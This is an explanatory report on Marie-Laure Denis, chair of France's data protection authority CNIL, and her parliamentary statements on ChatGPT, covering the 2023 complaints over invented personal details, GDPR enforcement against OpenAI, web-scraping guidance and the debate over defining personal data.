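# Marie-Laure Denis on ChatGPT and generative AI

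## Who is Marie-Laure Denis, and when has she spoken about generative AI?

Marie-Laure Denis is a senior French civil servant who has chaired the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's independent data protection authority, since 2 February 2019. The CNIL oversees how companies and public bodies use information about people. Since 2023 its work has included generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), particularly ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Denis has given her view of these systems several times to deputies in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French Parliament.

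According to the biography that the CNIL (2024) published when she began her second term, Denis has spent 20 years in independent regulatory authorities. She studied at the Institut d'études politiques in Paris and at the École nationale d'administration, then the training school for France's top officials. She is a member of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws and is the country's highest administrative court. She sat on the board of the broadcasting regulator from 2004 to 2011 and on the board of the telecoms and postal regulator until 2017, then spent two years on the energy regulator's sanctions committee.

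President Emmanuel Macron proposed her for a second term in November 2023. The law committees of both houses of Parliament heard her on 17 January 2024 and approved her nomination, and a decree at the end of that month gave her five more years. At the Assembly's hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2024), she named three challenges for the new term. The first was reconciling the development of AI with the protection of personal data, followed by mobile applications and the safety of children online.

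### What the CNIL can do

The CNIL dates from 1978. A college of 18 members, four of them parliamentarians, adopts its opinions and recommendations. The CNIL had 288 staff at the start of 2024. Denis told deputies that the British and German authorities each had more than 1,000. She set up an AI department in 2023.

Much of the work is advice. The college gives opinions on bills and decrees, and staff answer about 1,500 requests a year from companies and trade federations. A few selected projects get six months of close support in a "sandbox". Unlike some other sandboxes, it does not suspend any legal rules.

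The CNIL also handles complaints from the public. Denis told the law committee in December 2025 that the CNIL had received nearly 18,000 in 2024, up from about 7,000 a year before the current European rules applied, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025). Staff settle most complaints by getting the organisation to comply. Some lead to an inspection, which can be done on site, online, by examining documents or by questioning. In 2025, the CNIL carried out 323 inspections, about half of them following complaints, and issued 260 corrective measures, of which 84 were sanctions, according to Denis's testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026). The other measures included formal notices, which order an organisation to comply by a deadline.

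Denis can send a formal notice herself. She refers serious breaches to a separate panel, the *formation restreinte*, on which she does not sit. The panel can impose fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A simplified procedure for lesser breaches allows fines of up to €20,000, and the CNIL does not name the organisations it fines that way. Anyone the CNIL sanctions can appeal to the Conseil d'État.

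This division of labour limits the weight of her remarks in Parliament. She can describe the authority's position and start a case, but only the panel can find that a company has broken the law, and only the college can issue formal guidance.

### What the GDPR protects

Most of this falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is already public. It also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the "controller", needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows use without consent unless people's rights and interests outweigh the interest pursued.

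Controllers must also follow a set of principles, of which accuracy matters most for chatbots. Personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date, and controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong for the purpose they are used for. The CNIL enforces this principle in other fields. Denis told the law committee in 2025 that the sanctions panel had reprimanded the interior and justice ministries over a police file of people involved in past criminal cases and ordered them to update it.

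Individuals have rights they can use themselves. Four of them recur in every discussion of generative AI, and all four appear on the CNIL's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)*, a page for the general public:

- Access: to learn whether an organisation holds data about you, and to obtain a copy.
- Rectification: to have wrong data corrected.
- Erasure: to have data deleted, for example because the organisation no longer needs them or never had the right to use them.
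- Objection: to oppose a use of your data. Where the controller relies on legitimate interest it must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

The controller normally has a month to respond. Nobody designed these rights with language models in mind. They are easiest to apply to a file or a database, where a clerk can find the entry under a name and change it.

Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates in several EU countries is overseen mainly by the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. For most of the very large platforms, that country is Ireland. The CNIL still receives complaints from people in France, but it passes them on and follows the investigation from outside. The lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities, including the CNIL. If they object and the authorities cannot settle the matter,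 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the EU's authorities sit, can impose a binding decision. Denis (2024), in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, counted eleven binding decisions since 2018, mostly addressed to the Irish authority. The one-stop-shop rule doesn't cover companies with no establishment in the EU, so any national authority can act against them directly.

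A second EU law, the AI Act of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Denis wrote in the same answers, while the Act was still being negotiated, that it would complement the GDPR and that AI systems using personal data would have to comply with both.

### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Developers first collect the training data, much of it from the open web, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. The training procedure then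 slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection. Developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.

Denis (2023), in *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*, explained the same idea to deputies by contrasting AI systems, which find the relevant parameters themselves by statistical means, with ordinary algorithms, whose rules people write. Her example of an ordinary algorithm was Parcoursup, the French system for university admissions. She said that GPT-3, a 2020 model that preceded the first version of ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters, which developers had derived from hundreds of millions of documents.

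To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model doesn't look up records about a person unless the application also runs a web search and feeds in the results. For a famous person, the most likely continuation is often true because the training data repeat it many times. For someone with little information online, the model may produce a false date of birth or criminal conviction that fits the sentence. Specialists call this a hallucination, which Denis described to deputies as a plainly false answer that the system presents as certain fact.

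Denis told deputies in 2023 that inspections of a chatbot should cover the chat application, the training data and the underlying model.

### The record of her statements, 2023–2026

The CNIL had taken up the subject before Denis first addressed deputies on it at length. Its action plan, the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), came out on 16 May 2023 and extended the authority's work to generative AI, large language models and chatbots. In June, slides by a staff member, Félicien Vallet (2023), noted that people had filed complaints about ChatGPT and that a procedure was under way. Denis later said that the plan was her initiative, but the wording of both documents belongs to the institution and its staff. Her own statements are these:

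| Date | Occasion | Kind of evidence | How much concerns generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2023 | National Assembly fact-finding mission on AI and personal data | Prepared remarks by Denis | Nearly all on AI, much of it generative |
| 15 January 2024 | Questionnaire before her nomination hearing | Written answers by Denis | One question in twelve, on the AI Act; no mention of ChatGPT |
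| 17 January 2024 | Nomination hearing, law committee | Opening statement and answers, published by the Assemblée nationale | About a page of the opening statement and a few answers |
| 17 December 2025 | Hearing on the CNIL's work, law committee | Opening statement and answers, published by the Assemblée nationale | A few remarks; AI is one subject among several |
| 15 April 2026 | Committee of inquiry on digital dependence | Testimony under oath, published by the Assemblée nationale | In passing |

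These five occasions are a small part of the CNIL's dealings with Parliament. By Denis's count, parliamentary bodies heard the authority 36 times in 2024 and 2025, 16 of them in the Senate. The Senate's law committee also questioned her later on the morning of 17 January 2024.

The September 2023 remarks are the fullest source for Denis's thinking on ChatGPT. The seven-page text covers understanding the technology, supporting those who build it, and inspecting it, in that order. It is a prepared text, with the usual warning that only the words as spoken are authoritative, so it doesn't include her answers to questions. The remarks are also early, from a time when Denis expected the AI Act to apply in 2025 at the earliest and promised that the CNIL would publish its position on the GDPR and generative AI before the end of 2023. Four months later she told the law committee that the first recommendations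 had appeared and the full set would follow by the summer. She argued for moving quickly because people were adopting the technology so fast. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok, and an Odoxa poll had found that one French person in five had used it.

The mission she addressed seems to have ended with a report by two deputies, *Rapport d'information sur les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024), which the Assembly registered in February 2024. Both men also took part in her nomination hearing. Philippe Pradal was the rapporteur, and the written answers of 15 January respond to his questionnaire. They are careful and institutional in tone, and their content on AI mostly concerns which body should enforce the AI Act. Stéphane Rambaud asked her whether the CNIL meant to be the policeman of generative AI. She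 replied that it would have a major role in regulating AI systems and left the choice of a coordinating body to the government.

At her nomination hearing, Denis described the tension between the GDPR's demands and AI developers' needs, and argued that existing law could adapt, as it had for search engines. She also said that the CNIL should take care not to hold back a possible French ChatGPT. As a candidate for reappointment, she had reasons to sound both firm and friendly to business, and these remarks were more a statement of conviction than a legal analysis. A deputy from the Rassemblement National complained at the hearing that a spokesman for the president's party had used AI to doctor a video of Marine Le Pen's New Year greetings. Denis said that a reliable way to identify AI-generated content, such as a marking, would be a big step forward.

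By December 2025, generative AI had become one of many topics Denis addressed, from police cameras to encryption. She rejected the claim that regulation explains Europe's lag in AI, pointing out that most of the AI Act did not yet apply and that Europe attracts only 5% of the world's venture capital. She warned about employees who expose their organisation's data by using an AI agent whose security they have not checked. Her one concrete example from generative AI was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which tells users of some of its services when it trains its AI on their data and offers them a form to object. Denis attributed this to a power struggle in which regulators had cited a market of 450 million consumers. She gave no dates or documents for that account.

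Denis's testimony of April 2026 carries the most formal weight, because witnesses before a committee of inquiry must swear to tell the truth, but it is where she said the least about chatbots. The committee was investigating France's dependence on foreign digital suppliers, and most of the questions concerned cloud hosting, advertising trackers and fines. Denis raised AI when she mentioned American companies offering collaborative and AI tools to French schools. She said the GDPR could not in itself forbid this, but that the practice deepened dependence and might expose the data of pupils and teachers. Her general remarks on the law are more useful. She said that the GDPR is technologically neutral, and that a pending European proposal to narrow the definition of personal data worried her greatly. Two of her staff, Thomas Dautieu and Florent Della Valle, also testified under oath and took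 some of the technical questions. Dautieu answered the one on collecting consent through the browser.

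## What did the 2023 complaints about ChatGPT allege, and what became of them?

In complaints to the CNIL, people alleged that OpenAI failed to tell them what it did with their data and that ChatGPT made up facts about them. The CNIL announced a procedure in April 2023. It had held the complaints for five months when Denis gave deputies her fullest account of ChatGPT, in September 2023. By March 2026 it had still published no decision.

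### Two complaints, then five

Events began in Italy. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Racking Up Privacy Complaints in EU, Regulators Asked to Investigate* described a few weeks later. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after seeing press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Vallet's *IA génératives* (2023) lists the Garante's four concerns: what OpenAI told the people whose data had trained the model, the legal basis for building it, the inaccuracy of some of the data, and the lack of any age check.

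The French complaints came after the Italian order. On 5 April the CNIL confirmed to the news agency AFP that it had received two, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). Zoe Vilain, of the campaign group Janus International, complained that OpenAI never asked her to agree to terms of use or a privacy policy when she tried to open an account. David Libeau, a developer, had asked ChatGPT about himself. It gave some personal information, and when he asked for more, it described websites he had not created and online events he had not organised.

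A week later there were five complaints. On 13 April the CNIL announced a "review procedure" covering all of them (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). One came from Éric Bothorel, a deputy in President Macron's party, who said that ChatGPT had invented details about him, such as his date of birth and job history. The National Assembly publishes its members' dates of birth, so the correct date was publicly available.

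On the same day, Spain's authority opened its own inquiry, and the EDPB set up a task force for national authorities to share information and coordinate. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed blocking ChatGPT. He nevertheless thought it did not comply with the GDPR, CPO Magazine reported, but any ban was a matter for the CNIL.

The three complaints whose complainants are known call for different remedies. Vilain's was about what OpenAI tells its users. The GDPR requires a company to tell people why it collects their data, on what legal basis, and what rights they have. It doesn't require people to agree to a privacy policy, so her complaint is strongest if read as a claim that OpenAI had not informed her. OpenAI could fix that with a proper notice at sign-up. Bothorel's complaint was about false output, which a notice can't correct. Libeau's involved both problems, because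 ChatGPT had given him real information about himself before it started making things up, and someone in that position may well want to know what else the company holds.

OpenAI's dealings with the Garante that month support this. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if OpenAI met a list of demands. By 28 April OpenAI had taken nine measures and ChatGPT was back in Italy. Vallet reported that the company now explained how it used data, let users and non-users object, and offered to erase inaccurate data, though correcting the data appeared impossible. These measures largely addressed a complaint like Vilain's, but they offered someone in Bothorel's position, at most, deletion of the inaccurate data.

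### What Denis said about them

Denis (2023) devoted one sentence of her September 2023 remarks, *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données personnelles*, to hallucinations, which she defined as plainly false answers presented as certain fact. The sentence ends a paragraph on technical weaknesses that also covers attackers who corrupt training data and doctored inputs that make a system label a panda as a monkey. She did not connect hallucinations to the accuracy principle or say whether a false statement about a person breaks the law.

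Her definition also misses the hardest cases, because a hallucination about a little-known person is seldom "plainly" false to anyone but that person. Bothorel could see at once that his date of birth was wrong, but a stranger could not, and the harm depends on strangers believing the error.

Denis did not mention the five complaints either, although she cited Bothorel's 2020 report on public data policy to support her case for more staff. In her written answers of January 2024, she said that the CNIL would have to examine GDPR complaints about AI, but did not mention the ones it already had. At the nomination hearing two days later, Rambaud's question began with ChatGPT, but Denis did not mention the complaints in her reply.

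According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, Denis confirmed at that same hearing that the CNIL was inspecting the algorithms of the national family benefits fund, then declined to give details because the inspection was under way. Although regulators have good reason to be discreet about open cases, she could have done the same for ChatGPT, since the CNIL had already announced that procedure. Her foreword to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024) reports a record 16,433 complaints for the year but does not mention those about ChatGPT. The report's highlights include the AI action plan of May 2023 but not the procedure of April. These omissions suggest that she preferred to present the CNIL's work on AI as guidance, though they don't show what she thought of the complaints' merits.

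### Why an invented birth date is a data protection matter

The GDPR does not require information to be true to count as personal data. If ChatGPT gives a date of birth for Bothorel, the answer identifies him and attributes a fact to him, so it is personal data as soon as it appears on the screen, whether or not the date is in the training text. Generating and displaying the answer is processing, and OpenAI is the controller. The accuracy principle therefore applies to the answer itself, even if every document in the training data was correct.

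The model produces such a date in its normal operation. If it has learned nothing useful about the person, it spreads the probability over many dates, and the software still picks one. A blind guess at the day and month is right about once in 365 attempts. The guess reads as fluently as a true answer, and a second attempt may produce a different date. Unlike a mistake copied from a newspaper, an invented date has no source that someone can find and correct.

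In a June 2023 slide, the CNIL's Vallet asked whether inaccurate content about a person breaches the GDPR, but left the question unanswered. The group noyb, founded in Vienna by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, argued in an April 2024 complaint that it does. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for Schrems, according to National Law Review's *Watchdog Files GDPR Privacy Complaint Over ChatGPT’s Hallucinations*. Dataconomy (2024) reported that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was technically impossible.

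Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* disputed noyb's reasoning on the grounds that ChatGPT does not take its sentences from a database, so there is no entry to correct. On this view, the complaint is like demanding that a friend who repeats a false rumour explain and correct it under the GDPR. The comparison is a weak argument against applying the law, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities and OpenAI runs a commercial service, but it raises a stronger doubt about what a remedy could consist of.

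OpenAI has a better defence in the wording of the principle, which measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing. The company could say that ChatGPT is meant to produce plausible text and that it warns users about mistakes. In its May 2024 report, the EDPB task force found that such warnings help people avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). That supports Bothorel and noyb, but the task force's views were preliminary while national investigations continued, and it had no power to decide a case.

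### Who could act against OpenAI

In 2023 any national authority, including the CNIL, could act on complaints about ChatGPT because OpenAI had no recognised main establishment in the EU. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, several authorities sent the company a common set of questions drawn up by the task force. The topics included the legal basis, data retention and people's rights.

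Accounts of when this changed differ slightly, because OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary well before the subsidiary affected jurisdiction. OpenAI told the court in Rome that it had formed OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Irish authority notified OpenAI on 15 February 2024 that it recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment for GDPR purposes. Ireland became the lead authority from that date.

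The CNIL therefore had ten months from the opening of its procedure in which it could have ruled alone, which is not long for a case of this kind. The Garante had started earlier and acted faster, but it notified OpenAI of its formal allegations only on 26 January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November 2024.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It alleged five breaches:

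- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach of March 2023.
- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis before it trained its models on personal data.
- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The list does not include accuracy, one of the original concerns. The Garante later told the court that it had fined only infringements that were complete before 15 February 2024 and had sent the Irish authority its files on those that continued. False answers about people would be among the continuing infringements, since ChatGPT went on producing them.

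The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It relied on a July 2019 EDPB opinion, which the French and Swedish authorities had requested. Under that opinion, a company that acquires a main establishment in the EU during an investigation comes under the one-stop shop, and the pending case moves to the lead authority. The Garante argued that the rule covered only continuing infringements. The judge pointed out that, by its own wording, the opinion is concerned "mainly" with these, which leaves room for others. He or she held that the test is whether an authority has already adopted its final decision, which the Garante had not done in February 2024.

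The court's full reasoning came out in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) includes an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stressed that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling therefore doesn't clear the company, and it leaves Europe without a decision on how the law applied to ChatGPT at its launch. The Garante had said in March that it needed to see the reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

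### Where the complaints stand in 2026

By March 2026, neither the CNIL nor any other European authority except the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Its author recalls that an official from another country announced, shortly after the Italian fine, that their own decision on OpenAI was ready and would be out imminently, but it never appeared.

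The most likely explanation for the French silence is that the CNIL sent the complaints to the Irish data protection authority. Denis wrote in January 2024 that when the CNIL passes complaints to another authority, it presses that authority to start work promptly. The Irish authority took the lead on OpenAI in February 2024, and the company told the Tribunale di Roma that various European authorities had already sent their files to Ireland. French courts don't have to follow an Italian court of first instance, but if they took the same view as the Rome judge, the CNIL would have lost the power to fine OpenAI over the 2023 complaints when the Irish authority took the lead.

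The CNIL may also have closed some of the complaints without announcing it. In 2023 it rejected or closed 16,551 complaints and imposed 42 sanctions, so most complaints end with no public decision. Vilain's complaint would have been the easiest to close this way, since OpenAI changed its notices within weeks.

Later complaints about false output have fared no better. In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented biographical details. In March 2025 noyb brought a second case, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. A year later, no authority had published a final decision on the Polish case or on either of noyb's. Because noyb filed both complaints after February 2024, the Irish authority leads on them. It has shown it can move quickly on training data. It persuaded Meta to pause its AI training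 plans in June 2024 and took X to court that August over the training of the chatbot Grok, but neither case concerned what a chatbot says about a person.

Canada, which has no one-stop shop, completed its investigation of OpenAI. Its federal regulator announced the investigation on 4 April 2023, the day before the CNIL confirmed its first two complaints. On 6 May 2026 Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2026), announced the findings it had reached with its Canadian counterparts. During the investigation, OpenAI retired versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and limited the personal information it collected to train its current models.

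## Why does she say existing data protection law already covers generative AI?

Denis argues that companies building and running generative AI handle personal data in ways the law already regulates, such as collecting it, storing it and using it to produce answers. She has only made this argument in parts, on three occasions between 2023 and 2026, and the CNIL worked out most of the detail in guidance. The argument holds up well for the texts a company collects and the answers a chatbot gives, but less well for the trained model itself.

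### From files to language models

In September 2023, Denis told deputies that AI is in practice the latest generation of the data-processing algorithms that computing has produced for more than 40 years. She therefore saw it as continuous with the processing that the CNIL has regulated since 1978. The GDPR's definition of processing supports her, because it covers almost any operation on personal data, whether a person wrote the rules for it or a statistical procedure produced them. A company that copies a web forum collects the data of the people who posted there, and it uses those data when it trains a model on the copy.

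In April 2026, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale, she said that the GDPR is technologically neutral, which means it also applies to new techniques. She was summing up ten years of the regulation, not answering a question about chatbots, but the same principle appears in the GDPR's preamble. If protection depended on the technique, a company could escape the law by changing its software.

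The AI Act doesn't change this. Its final text, from June 2024, expressly leaves the GDPR intact, as Denis had expected that January. The two laws impose different requirements. For software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using the applicants' CVs and a notice informing them of that use. A company that documented its system well would still break the GDPR if it had trained the system on CVs it had no right to reuse.

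Developers can know that data protection law applies to generative AI without knowing how to comply with it. The CNIL conceded in its May 2023 action plan that the legal framework for training and using generative AI needed clarifying, and Denis listed this task among her priorities that September.

### Why public text still needs a legal basis

The GDPR has no general exemption for the public web pages that supply much of a model's training data. If a local newspaper names a tennis club treasurer who resigned over missing money, the article contains personal data, and it still does after a developer copies it along with a billion others. Denis told deputies in 2023 that inspectors should check that people can use their rights over training data even when the data come from open sources.

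The CNIL's guidance on this took two years. Its college adopted a first recommendation on 18 January 2024, the day after Denis's nomination hearing. She signed the *Délibération n° 2024-011 du 18 janvier 2024* (2024) as chair, but another commissioner, Claude Castelluccia, presented the text, and it is the institution's. It covers topics such as defining a purpose, choosing a legal basis and selecting data. In *AI system development*, its summary of the recommendations, the CNIL rejected some developers' objection that nobody can define a purpose for a model whose abilities emerge only in training.

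The harder question was which legal basis a developer could use. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so most private developers turn to legitimate interest. The CNIL issued its recommendations on that basis in June 2025, as MLex's *AI model providers see France issue legitimate interest guidance* (2025) reported. The English version, the CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), sets three conditions:

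- The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. A commercial interest can qualify.
- The processing must be necessary, so the developer must have no less intrusive way of reaching the same goal, for example with fewer personal data.
- The effect on people must not be disproportionate, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

In the CNIL's examples, an image developer would probably fail if it gathered images indiscriminately from the web, including from pornographic sites, took no steps against memorisation and gave its purpose as "the provision of new services". A developer of a text generator would generally pass if it used only freely accessible content that people had clearly made public, respected copyright objections, limited what the model memorised and made it easier for people to exercise their rights. A company that had already scraped the web before 2023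 could hardly meet all of these conditions in retrospect.

Before finalizing this text, the CNIL consulted the public and received 62 contributions, including 28 from private companies and three from civil society associations. According to the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), many contributors argued that people cannot reasonably expect anyone to scrape their data for AI, and could not have known of the possibility before ChatGPT. The CNIL replied that expectations depend on the case, and it added criteria such as the type of site and any restrictions the site sets. It also reasoned that people may now know that others reuse what they post. That may be true of someone posting in 2025, but it is a poor answer for someone who described an illness on a forum in 2009.

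After the consultation, the CNIL made one safeguard compulsory. Developers must exclude sites whose owners use a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, to refuse scraping. Both are common and easy for software to recognise. But the site's owner, not the treasurer in the newspaper article, decides whether to use them. *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), from the CNIL's own innovation laboratory, describes such opt-out methods as fallible and ill-suited to personal data.

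The CNIL has also called for a specific legislative framework for scraping. *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), its guidance on the practice, notes this, states that scraping is not illegal in itself, and gives advice that applies in the meantime. This doesn't contradict Denis, since a law can cover a practice and still need supplementing. But it suggests that the authority she chairs finds the existing rules on scraping less complete than her general statements imply.

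Other European authorities have taken a similar line. The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could support AI development under certain conditions. On 7 July 2026 it adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and took comments until 30 October. In *Caught in the web*, the law firm Slaughter and May interprets the draft as making legitimate interest the most likely legal basis and almost ruling out consent, though "the bar remains high".

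### Does the model itself contain personal data?

A trained model consists of parameters, and nobody can find the treasurer's name in a particular place among them. In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg concluded in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It argued that the relations a model learns between fragments of text no longer carry information about any particular person. On this view, the GDPR would still cover the collection of the training data, the questions users type and the answers they get. But keeping the model on a server would not count as processing, and a company could lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

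The EDPB took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract data about the people in the training set from it and that a user could obtain such data by questioning it, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities must therefore judge each model separately, on the developer's evidence.

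Memorisation is the best argument for the EDPB's approach. French mobile numbers begin with 06 or 07 followed by eight more digits, so someone who knew the prefix and guessed the rest at random would be right once in 100 million attempts. If a model with no access to the web gives a private person's correct number whenever a user asks for it, the number must be in the parameters in some form. It is just as retrievable when it is spread over many of them. Hamburg's reasoning is more convincing for details that the model saw once and cannot reproduce, and there may be far more of those.

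The CNIL follows the EDPB. The CNIL's guidance recommends that developers remove duplicates and rare items from the training data, because models tend to memorise them, and filter the model's output. If a developer can then show that nobody can extract personal data from the model, it may treat the model as anonymous. In 2023 Denis had spoken of data "included" in the trained model, so she was already assuming that a model could contain personal data. If Hamburg were right that it cannot, her argument would still apply to a chatbot's training and answers, but people would have no rights over the model itself.

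### Support first, then inspection

In September 2023, Denis said she was convinced that regulation must come with practical support for companies, and that the CNIL also needed the means to audit AI systems. The CNIL had already chosen three digital companies for close support, including Hugging Face, which was founded by French entrepreneurs and runs a platform for sharing AI models. It was also advising suppliers of the "augmented" video surveillance planned for the 2024 Olympics.

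In her written answers of January 2024, Denis described the method as "consult, clarify, inspect" and modelled it on the CNIL's work on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The CNIL first published guidelines and gave companies time to adapt, then began inspecting and fining. The cookie work shows that this method can work, including against very large companies. By April 2026 the CNIL had imposed €953 million in cookie fines, and Denis said most sites now let visitors refuse cookies on the first screen.

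It may not work as well for chatbots. Cookies fall under a separate EU directive on electronic communications, and the one-stop shop does not apply to them, so the CNIL could fine the largest foreign platforms itself. A chatbot's use of personal data falls under the GDPR, and the Irish authority now leads on OpenAI. The CNIL can still advise French developers, but it has less power to follow up on its advice for the services most people use.

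### Costs, benefits and a limit

Companies object that these rules slow down European developers while competitors elsewhere use any data they find. Several contributors to the CNIL's consultation said access to web data was a matter of competitiveness because rivals had already scraped it. In April 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the committee of inquiry, asked Denis what complying with the GDPR costs and what benefits it brings.

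According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, Denis acknowledged that studies generally point more to the GDPR's costs than to its benefits, a question on which the CNIL had held an academic event in May 2025. She said the costs are real and probably weigh less on larger organisations, but that many of them arise only once. She also described benefits that companies seldom notice. The GDPR makes a company work out what data it holds and delete what it doesn't need, and good practice helps it win tenders and reassures a buyer who examines its books. As evidence of the security benefits, she said the CNIL received notice of 45 data breaches in 2025 that each affected more than a million people. In her view, basic measures such as a second login check would have prevented 80% of breaches on that scale.

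This is a fair defence of the GDPR for a retailer or a hospital. It is less useful for generative AI, because none of her examples involves training a model, where the main drawback is giving up data that a competitor uses. And if costs weigh less on large organisations, they weigh more on a French start-up than on OpenAI or Google. Denis gave a better answer on AI in December 2025, when she said that many people distrust the technology and that suitable regulation is the best way to reassure them, though she offered no figures for that either.

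She also accepts that the GDPR has limits, giving the example of American AI tools offered to French schools, which it cannot in itself forbid. The law sets conditions for using personal data and sending them abroad, but it does not ban a supplier for being American. Since July 2023, a European Commission decision has allowed transfers to American companies that join an agreed framework, and national authorities have to accept that decision. A school can therefore comply with the GDPR and still become dependent on a supplier subject to foreign law. Denis treats this as a question of public policy, and wants the state to set an example in the everyday tools it chooses.

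### The dispute over the definition of personal data

Denis's argument depends on what counts as personal data, so a proposed change to the definition worries her. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for a holder who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. In December Denis told the law committee that the CNIL was not opposed in principle to adjusting the GDPR, but warned against narrowing its central concepts.

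Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that drafts letters to patients. The clinic replaces the name on each consultation note with a code, keeps the list that links codes to names, and sends the notes to a developer. The notes are personal data for the clinic, but they would not be for the developer, who has no list and no other way to identify the patients. The developer could train a model on them without having a legal basis, informing anyone or answering requests for erasure. If the developer then passed the notes to an insurer that knew the dates of the patients' appointments, the insurer could use the dates to work out whom many of the notes were about, and the notes would be personal data again in the insurer's hands.

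Denis objected in April 2026 that the same data could then count as personal for one company and not for another. Each company would have to judge its own ability to identify people and revise that judgement as technology improved. Some would get it wrong by mistake, and others because it suited them. They would risk sanctions, but in the meantime people would lose protection for their data, which might be sent to third parties abroad. She said this would make the rules more complex rather than simpler.

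The Commission says the EU's Court of Justice already reasons this way. In September 2025 the Court ruled on a case about coded comments from shareholders and creditors, which the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court accepted that such comments could be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The Commission wants to write this into the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission presented the whole package as saving business €5 billion by 2029.

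Denis therefore oversimplifies when she calls the present rules "binary", because the Court had already held that whether data are personal depends partly on who holds them. She has a stronger case that the Commission goes further than the Court. The Court held that when a holder gives data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data count as personal for the holder too in that transfer. Under the Commission's text, data do not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. In the example, the developer would need a legal basis to send the notes to the insurer under the Court's approach, but might not need one under the Commission's.

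The EU's governments have since come to agree with her on this point. The Council of the EU, which represents them, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names by codes. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification.

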